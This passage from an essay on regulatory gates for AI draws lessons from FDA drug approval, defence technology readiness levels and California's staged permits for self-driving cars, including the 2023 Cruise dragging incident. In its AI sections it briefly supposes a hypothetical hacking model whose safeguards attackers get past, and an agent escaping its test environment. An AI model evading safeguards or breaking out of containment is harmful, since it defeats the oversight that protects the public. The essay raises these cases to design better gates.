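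A single trial also leaves no backup if something goes wrong. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* assumes a 4 percent chance that a supply failure, such as a broken refrigerator, spoils a trial's data. The chance of having no intact data is then 4 percent with one trial, compared with 0.16 percent with two independent trials.

### The FDA moves to one trial

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would be the new default. Such evidence might be animal studies, results for a related disease, or data on similar drugs. Congress had allowed this as an option since 1997.

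In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept the arithmetic for inert substances but argue that companies no longer test such substances blindly, because they usually know how a drug is meant to act and can check in the body whether it does. Their example is the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and whose effect later showed in national death statistics. They add that second trials can take years, that reviewers could examine one trial more closely than two, and that two badly designed trials give false assurance.

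The FDA's move to a single-trial default changes less in practice than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the most common number of studies behind a new drug had been one since 2017. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that over half of approvals already relied on one trial with supporting evidence. In *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), BioCentury doubts that the change will bring the "surge" in drug development that the two officials predicted.

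But cancer and rare-disease drugs already tended to need only one trial. The new default therefore mostly affects drugs for common diseases, as AJMC points out, and a false approval of one of these drugs reaches the most people.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the policy might also require the agency to justify asking for a second trial, where a company used to have to justify leaving it out. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, made a similar complaint to STAT when the plan first leaked, calling it "self disempowerment". Richard Pazdur, a senior regulator who had just left the agency, later said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

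Others objected mainly to the procedure. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, told Al-Faruque it was "very dangerous" for a two-page editorial to change how the agency reviews drugs. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer group's newsletter, asked in *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026) whether the policy would outlast the two officials, who have both since left office. A draft guide that followed in June is not binding and is more careful than the article. In it, the FDA writes that one trial at the usual error rate may let through too many false positives when a drug has poor prospects. Clinical Supply Leader reports that leaders of Europe's drug regulator argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position". Their agency accepts a single trial only if it is exceptionally convincing.

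Like AI developers, a public agency rewrote the standard for its own gates, and it gave less explanation than Anthropic gives in its change log.

### Deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees and the agency has had to meet review deadlines, now about ten months for an ordinary review and six for a priority one. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs. If 1 percent of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, about 5 percent of the deadline drugs would be.

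The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.3 to 27.8, is wide because companies withdraw very few drugs. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly higher risk to a very large increase. Cohen and colleagues note that later work, some of it by FDA staff, challenged the result.

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006), often cited as evidence on the other side, examined all new drugs submitted from May 1981 to February 2006 and later sold. It found no statistically significant difference in black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is evidence against the claim that the law made drugs less safe overall. It does not contradict Carpenter and colleagues, because reviewers could have rushed just before deadlines and done better work the rest of the time, for instance with the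 extra staff the fees paid for.

Regulators also seem to rush when no law requires it. Cohen and colleagues found that 18.6 percent of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. The December drugs had about 20 percent more reports of harm. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies did not seem to be timing their applications to land in December. The researchers think officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

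They estimate that this causes at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They start with 77 December drugs a year and 1,200 reports per drug at the normal rate, count 20 percent more as extra reports, and assume that 7.6 percent of those extra reports are deaths. The estimate is rough because a report about a suspected drug doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, and the American part of the 20 percent is only borderline statistically significant with full controls. They also cannot tell whether hasty review is bad on balance, since it gets good drugs to patients sooner. They suggest an inexpensive remedy: reviewing December approvals again in January, before the drugs go on sale.

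### Surrogate measures

Finding out whether a drug extends life can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate, a measure they can observe sooner, such as whether a tumour shrinks. A surrogate is misleading if improving it doesn't improve the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. Researchers later ran a trial that counted deaths and found that two of these drugs increased them. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

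Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let drugs for serious conditions win approval based on a surrogate measure if the company then runs a confirmatory trial. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports on a 2024 study in which Liu, Cliff and Kesselheim followed 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. Each had had at least five years for its confirmatory trial. Only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit, but 63 percent had become regular approvals. Companies withdrew another 22 percent, and trials for the remaining 15 percent were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

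The gap exists largely because the FDA accepted a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. In the wider set of approvals up to 2023, 44 percent of conversions to regular approval relied on how long patients went before their cancer grew, and 40 percent on how long they lived. Seven conversions relied on tumour shrinkage. One drug received regular approval although its confirmatory trial had failed. Some of these drugs may well help patients, since those with no demonstrated benefit were often not tested for one. But Cliff points out that the agency gives up much of its leverage at conversion, when it becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

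The programme has improved in one respect. Over the same years, the time it took to withdraw a drug that had shown no benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

Safety problems also often appear after approval. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of ordinary approvals, so it can't show how much of this was due to the faster route. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Regulators probably find more problems when they require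 someone to look for them, so a high number of warnings is weak evidence that a gate is bad.

### Trials that nobody saw

Companies run most trials themselves and have good reason to publicise the successful ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had records of 74 trials and considered 38 of them positive. Journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, they published only three as clear failures and 11 in a form that made them look successful, and they did not publish the remaining 22. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had worked, while the FDA's figure was 51 percent.

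Companies had to register trials with the regulator in advance, so it could see the failures. But it could still approve a drug that had succeeded twice and failed several times. A useless drug tested five times has about a 1 in 170 chance of passing at least two trials, nearly ten times the 1 in 1,600 advertised for the two-trial rule. The FDA says in its draft that it will weigh every trial together, which solves the problem only if the regulator knows about all of them.

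### The medicines that never came

Prasad and Makary estimate that bringing a drug to market easily takes more than seven years. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had cost patients far more than it saved them. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 afterwards. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many there would have been without the law, and blamed it for the whole fall. He saw little sign that the law had reduced the share of useless drugs. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on medicines.

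One reply to Peltzman is that new drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which did not yet require proof that they worked. The fall was less steep there, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline. Another reply is that he underestimated how many useless drugs there had been. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective, so some of the drugs that stopped arriving after 1962 would have been useless too. Even if both replies are right, the law may have done more harm than good, because losing a few drugs as good as imatinib would outweigh the benefit of keeping out a great many useless ones.

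The faster reviews after 1992 provide better evidence on delay. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years. If these estimates are roughly right, faster review did more good than harm, even if Carpenter and colleagues are also right about deadlines.

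How strict a gate should be also depends on what it guards against. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving a useless drug would be best for patients with each disease. The FDA's usual limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, they would accept 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer, they would accept only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. By their calculation, the FDA's single standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

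### What carries over to AI

Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that a drug stays the same after its trials, but an AI model may not. A developer that updates a model every few weeks can't run a five-year trial of each version, though it can fix a hosted model overnight, which a drug company can't do with pills.

Trials also need a comparison group. For everyday harms, AI developers could create one by giving a new version to a random half of their users and counting fraud complaints in each half. They can also test whether beginners get further with a hazardous laboratory task when a model helps them. But nobody can run a controlled trial of a dangerous model escaping, so gates for the worst harms have to rely on surrogate measures. The heartbeat drugs showed that such measures can mislead, and with AI there may be no later count of deaths that reveals the mistake in time.

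The independence of patients is the hardest feature of drug trials to reproduce in AI testing. Researchers can calculate a risk from 3,000 people because one patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient's more likely, but AI users share what they find. Suppose none of the twenty specialists in the hypothetical trial of Tern's safeguards had got through. By the same 3/*n* rule, up to 15 percent of similar attackers might still succeed, and one of them could publish the method for everyone else. Copies of a model also share their faults, so a thousand agents making the same mistake are closer to one observation than to a thousand independent ones.

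The TGN1412 trial confined the harm to six men because their reactions were fast and could not spread. A limited release of an AI model should catch problems of that kind, but it would protect less against an agent that breaks out of its test environment or a fault that appears only after months of use.

The lessons about institutions apply better to AI because they have little to do with chemistry. Like a drug regulator, an AI regulator would need to know about every test a developer ran, including the failures, and would be tempted to rush before a launch date. If it approved a model on early evidence, as regulators do for drugs under accelerated approval, it would need to keep the power to withdraw the model until the remaining evidence arrived.

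The evidence on costs applies least to AI. Companies spend much of their trial money on showing that drugs work, and Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law that required them to do so. New drugs had faced a safety gate since 1938. Under the main proposals for frontier models, developers would have to show that a model is safe enough, not that it is useful. The 1962 law also tightened the rules on testing, so some of the cost Peltzman found may have come from safety requirements. Even so, his figure is a poor guide to what a gate limited to a few catastrophic risks would cost.

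## What technology readiness levels certified

Technology readiness levels, unlike drug trials, measure only whether a technology works and how closely its tests have resembled real use. The US defence department nevertheless made one of the levels a gate for new weapons. Some programmes passed the gate on the basis of promises, and others took a route it did not cover.

### Nine levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version of the scale in 1974. Its seven levels gave engineers and managers a common way to describe how far a new technology was from being ready to fly. NASA later extended the scale to nine levels, and *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) set out the definitions that most later versions follow. One of Mankins's examples is a solar array made from a more efficient material. He describes only its test at level 5, and the other steps below apply his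 definitions to the same array.

| Level | What the definition requires | Evidence for the solar array |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Physicists measure how the material responds to light |
| 2 | A practical use proposed | Engineers sketch a satellite panel |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and experiment | A single cell gives about as much power as the calculations predicted |
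| 4 | Parts work together in a laboratory | Several cells, wired up on a bench, run a test circuit |
| 5 | Parts work in a relevant environment | A panel with its supports and power supply works in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A small but complete array works in the chamber or, if only space is realistic enough, in orbit |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full size works in space | A near-full-size array powers a test satellite |
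| 8 | The finished system passes its flight tests | The array for the real satellite passes every test before launch |
| 9 | The finished system works on a real mission | The satellite runs on it in orbit |

A redesigned product does not keep its old rating. Mankins says a new engine for a rocket already in service would start again at the level its own evidence supports. He also says the tests at levels 6 and 7 serve more to give managers confidence than to advance the research, and that not every technology goes through them.

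### From a scale to a legal gate

In *Best Practices* (1999), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), urged the Pentagon to adopt the scale, which then spread to weapons buying. Weapons programmes often began full development while engineers were still inventing parts the design relied on.

In January 2006 Congress wrote the level 6 test into the U.S. Code. Before a major programme could pass Milestone B, the decision to start full development, the official in charge had to certify that its technology had been "demonstrated in a relevant environment". From 2009 the official also needed a supporting independent review. Officials could waive the requirement for critical national security needs, but had to give Congress their reasons in writing within 30 days, according to the law's history on Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs*. After 2009, budget documents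 for a programme with a waiver also had to state prominently that it had not met the requirements. This was a sensible design because it allowed exceptions while requiring officials to disclose them.

Congress loosened the rule in December 2024. At the start of that year, the law still required the official to certify the demonstration (text reproduced by FindLaw). The new law turned the requirement into one of several "factors to be considered" and abolished the waiver. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described the aim of a similar proposal as "streamlining" the process. On the plain wording, an official can now approve a programme even after finding that its technology has not passed the level 6 test. The official must still ensure there is enough information to justify development, and must send Congress a written record within 15 days. A December 2025 law removed a different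 factor from the list but kept the demonstration.

Many new programmes never go through this gate. The Pentagon's faster "middle tier" route is for projects meant to finish within five years, and the law does not count them as major programmes whatever they cost. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, and that Pentagon policy did not clearly forbid this. Nine programmes that started with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to require mature technology at the start, or to develop the immature parts separately.

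### What immature technology cost

The best-known evidence for the gate is GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), which assessed 52 weapons programmes worth about $850 billion. GAO compared the rise in research and development costs over the first full estimate between programmes that met its readiness standard and those that did not. Its standard was level 7, a demonstration in real operating conditions. GAO then repeated the comparison using the Pentagon's lower standard, level 6.

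| Critical technologies when development began | Share of programmes | Average cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| All at level 7 or above | 10% | 4.8% |
| Some below level 7 | 90% | 34.9% |
| All at level 6 or above | 23% | 18.8% |
| Some below level 6 | 77% | 34.6% |

The 23 percent of programmes that met the Pentagon's standard include the 10 percent that met GAO's. If the averages weight programmes equally, the other 13 percent, which had reached level 6 but not level 7, overran by about (23 × 18.8 − 10 × 4.8) / 13, or 30 percent. That is almost as much as the programmes that failed both standards. On these figures, reaching level 6, which Congress chose for the gate, made little difference, and nearly all the benefit came from reaching level 7.

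A year later GAO found a similar gap, with costs growing by 2.6 percent in programmes that started with mature technology and 32.3 percent in those that started with immature technology. In the 2006 data, the cost of each finished weapon rose by less than 1 percent in the first group and nearly 27 percent in the second. A missile-warning satellite programme went from five satellites at $816 million each to three at $3.4 billion each, partly because its technology matured late. Average development time across 26 programmes grew by 17 percent, from about 155 months to 180, but that figure combines programmes with mature and immature technology.

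It is very plausible that unfinished inventions cause overruns, but these comparisons can't show how much a given programme would save by waiting. The mature group was ten percent of 52 programmes, or about five, so one bad overrun would have changed its average a lot. Programmes were not assigned to the groups at random, and those that used proven parts were probably less ambitious to begin with. Offices willing to start development before a technology is mature may also tend to underestimate costs. The figures may also overstate the saving, because money spent on maturing a technology before development begins does not count as an overrun.

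### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was meant to replace many of the Army's heavy armoured vehicles with lighter ones, linked by a single network to drones, sensors and soldiers. The Pentagon approved full development in May 2003, when about three-quarters of the technologies the programme needed were still immature. That same month, it adopted a policy telling officials to have the necessary knowledge before moving a programme to its next phase. The Army planned to mature the technologies during development, and the Pentagon accepted those plans in place of results.

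The technologies also depended on one another. The vehicles could have thinner armour because their crews would use the network to find the enemy first and active defences would stop incoming fire. If the network was late or unreliable, the vehicles would be unsuitable even if every part of them worked.

By 2006 the projected cost was $127.5 billion, the second highest of any weapons programme, and the Army had not yet held the main design review. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the programme after spending about $18 billion. Some of the technology went into other projects.

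The Army may well have meant its promises. But once development starts, jobs and contracts depend on it, and it becomes much harder to stop a programme for missing a milestone it should have met at the beginning. The Army was not unusual. In another 2006 report, GAO found that nearly 80 percent of the programmes it reviewed had not fully followed the Pentagon's policy.

### How ratings get inflated

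For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (2015), Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar interviewed people at seven organisations that used the scale. They identified 15 problems, which they grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the ratings.

The office running a programme often rates its own technology, which is one threat to the ratings' validity. In 2006, the Airborne Laser, a missile-destroying laser on a Boeing 747, had one fully mature critical technology and six that the programme office rated as nearly mature. In its best test by then, the laser had fired for just over ten seconds at 83 percent of its planned power. Officials said this was enough for 95 percent of the planned range. They may have been right, but they had a strong interest in the programme continuing.

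GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) recommends a team of experts independent of the programme. The team's first job is to identify the critical technologies. This matters as much as the rating, since an office can avoid rating a doubtful technology by leaving it off the list.

The phrase "relevant environment" is another weak point. Physics determines the relevant environment for the solar array, so if only orbit reproduces the conditions that decide success, the test must take place there. For a weapon, somebody has to choose. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a target-recognition system that does well in clear weather and fails in fog. An office that considers only clear weather relevant could truthfully report level 6 for that system.

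Ratings of separate parts can also hide the risk of combining them. When development of the Aerial Common Sensor, a planned Army spy plane, began in July 2004, one of its six critical technologies was mature. The Army later ended the development contract because fitting the equipment into the aircraft added too much weight. Even if all six technologies had been at level 9, they could still have been too heavy together. Engineers have proposed a separate scale for integration, but the Army did not formally use one in 2024, when the National Academies held its *Integration Readiness Levels* workshop on the idea.

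### Versions for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) adapted the scale for software that learns from data. Its version has ten levels, from 0 to 9, with a review at each. At level 0, only the head of the research team reviews the idea. Engineers join at level 3, and at level 4 the team must test the system on real data and discuss its ethics. The level 6 review must cover legal compliance. By level 8, when the company decides whether to release the system, the review panel should include a representative for everyone with a stake in it.

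A document called a TRL Card accompanies the system from level to level. In one example, a tool that helps doctors examine brain tissue is at level 4. It classifies the five main brain cancers with over 97 percent accuracy. According to the card, a different image source would require retraining the whole model, and a human expert must stay involved. Without the card, a hospital might see the accuracy figure and miss the need for retraining.

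Two of the rules would suit frontier models. First, a system gets the rating of its least mature essential part, so an agent that combines a well-tested model with a new browser tool is only as ready as the tool. Second, changing any part of a released system returns the whole system to level 7 or earlier. This second rule partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's worry about changes after approval, though frequent updates would mean constant retesting.

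Lavin and colleagues support the method with examples from projects that used it, but do not compare those projects with others. Most of the reviewers also come from the organisation building the system, so the reviews have the same weakness as the Pentagon's self-ratings.

Later versions add the risks that the original leaves out. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would make a military system meet a minimum standard in five areas before use:

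- alignment, meaning that it does what commanders intend and stays within the law
- justified confidence, based on tests in many conditions
- governance, including monitoring and a way to switch it off
- the quality of its data
- the training of the people who use it

The proposal acknowledges that it is hard to say how much alignment is enough, and it leaves the minimum standards to be worked out. It covers only narrow systems under human supervision, which excludes frontier models.

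Browne, Pike and Bailey present a related scale in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that in case studies using that scale, commercial systems at level 9 on the ordinary technology readiness scale could score as low as 1 once AI-specific risks were counted.

Vasquez and colleagues have built a tool in which several language models rate an AI project from a written description. If the description mentions a weakness, such as doubt about whether the developer may legally use its data, that limits the rating however good the test results are, but a weakness left out of the description has no effect. That is reasonable for a tool that works only from the text, but it would be a bad rule for a gate, because a developer could protect its rating by omitting weaknesses.

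They also require a rating to specify how broad a task it covers. This is a problem for frontier models, since the same model could be at level 9 for drafting emails and far lower for running a power station.

### A working system can be a dangerous one

The biggest problem with using readiness levels as a safety gate is that a more mature AI system may be more dangerous. A high rating is a capability result, so it is a reason to apply a gate rather than open one. Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, might reach level 3 by breaking into a toy network in a laboratory, level 6 by breaking into a realistic copy of a company's network, and level 9 by doing it reliably in the real world. A gate that opened at level 9 would release Tern when it was most useful to criminals.

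The scale would be more useful for rating safeguards. Tern's filters might be at level 4 if they stop a list of known tricks in the laboratory, at level 6 if they hold against the twenty specialists, and at level 7 after a trial with the forty security firms. A developer could then not present a laboratory result as proof that the filters work in practice. A safety case would still be needed to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

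A safeguard's rating would also go out of date. Conditions in orbit are much the same from one year to the next, but attackers keep looking for new ways round a filter, and one success can make an old test result worthless. In Lavin and colleagues' framework, a system's owners repeat the level 9 review at regular intervals after release. A safeguard should lose its rating if nobody has attacked it recently.

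## What staged permits for self-driving cars showed

Unlike readiness levels, which rate how mature a machine is, California's permits for self-driving cars limit how many people a machine can hurt while its maker is still learning. These permits are probably the closest thing to a capability gate with a long enough history to study, because a self-driving car runs on software that learns from data, changes often and stays under the company's control after release.

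### Three permits, and a separate one for passengers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required a permit for testing self-driving cars since September 2014, at first only with a driver behind the wheel. As Traffic Technology Today's *California DMV approves new rules for testing AVs without human drivers* reports, rules that took effect in April 2018 added permits for testing without a driver and for use by the public. A company now climbs a ladder:

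1. Testing with a safety driver. The company first tries the car in controlled conditions that imitate the roads it will use, and shows that it can pay $5 million in damages. On public roads, a trained employee or contractor sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over.
2. Driverless testing. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, but staff monitor the car from elsewhere. Members of the public may ride if they pay nothing.
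3. Deployment. The car operates outside any testing programme, and the public can use it.

Each permit covers stated conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and hours. A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC issues its own permits in steps, from free pilot rides to paid ones, with and without a safety driver. Either agency can stop the service.

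### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 California's DMV adopted much more detailed rules for its staged permits and opened the permits to heavy trucks for the first time. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the changes, the most visible of which is a minimum number of miles in self-driving mode.

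| Requirement | Cars and other light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a safety driver before driverless testing | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless miles before deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Share that may come from other states | None | Up to 400,000 at each stage |
| Miles with a safety driver before a major change to a driverless testing permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each stage. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), no other state requires a set number of test miles.

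The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the 50,000-mile figure came from the test data of companies that had already received driverless permits, and the 500,000-mile figure from what truck fleets had driven in other states. The department did not derive either figure from a level of risk that the public should accept, and it says it will not rely on mileage alone.

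California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to describe a safety case showing that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The description must cover 14 topics, including cybersecurity, remote staff, misuse and how the company tests for unknown dangers. The company must describe its evidence but does not have to submit all of it, and it may choose which engineering standards to follow. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review the submission.

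*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that nobody has defined "unreasonable risk". This leaves officials to set the standard for California's safety milestone. The state's other milestone, mileage, is exact but is weak evidence of safety.

A company with a driverless testing permit needs a modified permit, with more test miles and an updated safety case, to drive in a new area, at different hours, on another type of road or more than 15 miles per hour faster, but not to use a new version of its driving software. California's DMV had proposed that companies send in a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to it. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV dropped the idea after comments that nobody could tell which changes were "material". California has regulated this industry for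 over a decade, but Carpenter and Ezell's question about when a changed product needs a new approval is mostly unanswered here too.

The rules on what happens after approval are better developed. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous. Emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

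The DMV can also impose penalties short of suspension. It can cut the number of cars, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours, or put a safety driver back in the car. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing it has fixed the problem. The department normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a permit, but must act immediately if it finds that severe injury is likely before it could finish an investigation. A regulator that can only suspend a permit or leave it in place may hesitate to act on a moderate problem, so having smaller penalties available makes it more likely to act.

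Companies won some concessions while the DMV was drafting the rules. An early draft required a light or sign, readable from outside the car, to show firefighters and police whether the car was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The final version requires only an indicator inside the cabin. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the DMV had "accepted industry arguments" and made emergency scenes more hazardous.

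### What a clean record proves

The 3/*n* rule for rare side effects in drug trials also applies to miles driven. Suppose a car has a fixed chance *p* of some event, such as a fatal crash, in each mile. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean miles, set the chance of such a record to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

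When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would happen less than one time in twenty.

For 50,000 clean miles, 3/*n* is 6 events per 100,000 miles, or 6,000 per 100 million. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A car could therefore be thousands of times deadlier than a human driver and still have a good chance of covering the required distance without a fatal crash.

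In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that a self-driving car is safe. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its maker would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

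That is the best case, because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they were about as deadly as human drivers, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths to measure the death rate to within 20 percent, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish that a car is safe enough before the public uses it. They called for other test methods, and for rules designed to change as evidence comes in.

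The calculation is much less discouraging for common events. Human drivers have about 190 recorded crashes and 77 recorded injuries per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a car would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash, or 3.9 million without an injury, to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure.

California's minimum test mileage is far below both figures, but it can still reveal a very bad car. A car with ten times the human rate of reported crashes would have about a 39 percent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. A truck with the same crash rate would almost certainly crash during its required 500,000 miles. Companies also have to report hard braking and system failures, which happen more often than crashes and so provide additional information about safety.

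But a company can have crashes during the required 50,000 miles of testing and still apply, although it has to report them and the DMV can refuse the application. In the first stage, the safety driver also prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused, so even a crash-free record partly reflects the driver's skill. The mileage requirement is best understood as proof that a company has some experience on the roads it wants to use.

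A fleet of 2,500 cars, instead of a hundred, would drive the 275 million miles in about six months. But a company can hardly keep that many cars busy until it has paying customers, so the strongest evidence about deaths comes only after the last gate.

### Counting takeovers

For years the best-known measure of progress in California was the number of disengagements, the times a car left self-driving mode during testing. Companies had to report these every year, and journalists used the reports to rank them. Using one early set of reports, The Robot Report ranked Nissan third with 24 disengagements in 5,007 miles, or one every 208 miles. Zoox had one every 160 miles, and Mercedes had one almost every mile.

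These figures are a poor measure of which car was safest. Two companies might test identical software for 10,000 miles each. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over 50 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over five times. The second company looks ten times better because it took more risks with other people on the road. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet streets, or by moving its difficult tests to another state, where they did not count.

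The DMV stopped using the measure in 2026, saying it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction stopped the system from driving reliably, even if a later simulation suggests the car would have been fine. They therefore have much less reason to discourage cautious drivers from taking over, and they can no longer use their own simulations to justify leaving incidents out of their reports.

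Under the new measure, the company still decides what counts as a malfunction. Software can also hurt someone while working as designed, as a Cruise car's software did in San Francisco.

### Cruise, from August to October 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Its rival Waymo got the same permission. City officials had objected, partly because the cars kept getting in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine answering a call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

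At 9:29 pm on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street against the light, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then carried out a routine for clearing the road after a collision, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

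The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated for the boards of Cruise and GM. According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on its report, an engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved after the impact. Later that morning, senior managers and more than 100 employees knew that it had dragged the pedestrian. Many of them were more concerned about news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the original collision.

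Cruise's staff briefed regulators the same day. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". But in meetings with NHTSA (the federal road safety agency), the DMV and the highway patrol, a poor internet connection made the video freeze or go black, and the staff did not mention the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it.

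Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, sent that afternoon, left out the dragging. So did a second one eight days later, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed it to add the information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It asked Cruise for a more complete video on 10 October, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Nine days later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

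Quinn Emanuel reviewed about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm found that nobody had set out to deceive the regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to government. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes the firm's finding that employees "remained silent" when they should have made sure the regulators understood what they probably could not see.

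Cruise accepted these findings and published them, stressing that it had played or tried to play the full video. It had also uploaded the video to NHTSA within hours, and its employees said the CPUC had turned down an offer of a copy. The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. All of this supports the view that Cruise handled the matter badly but didn't plan a cover-up. But Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

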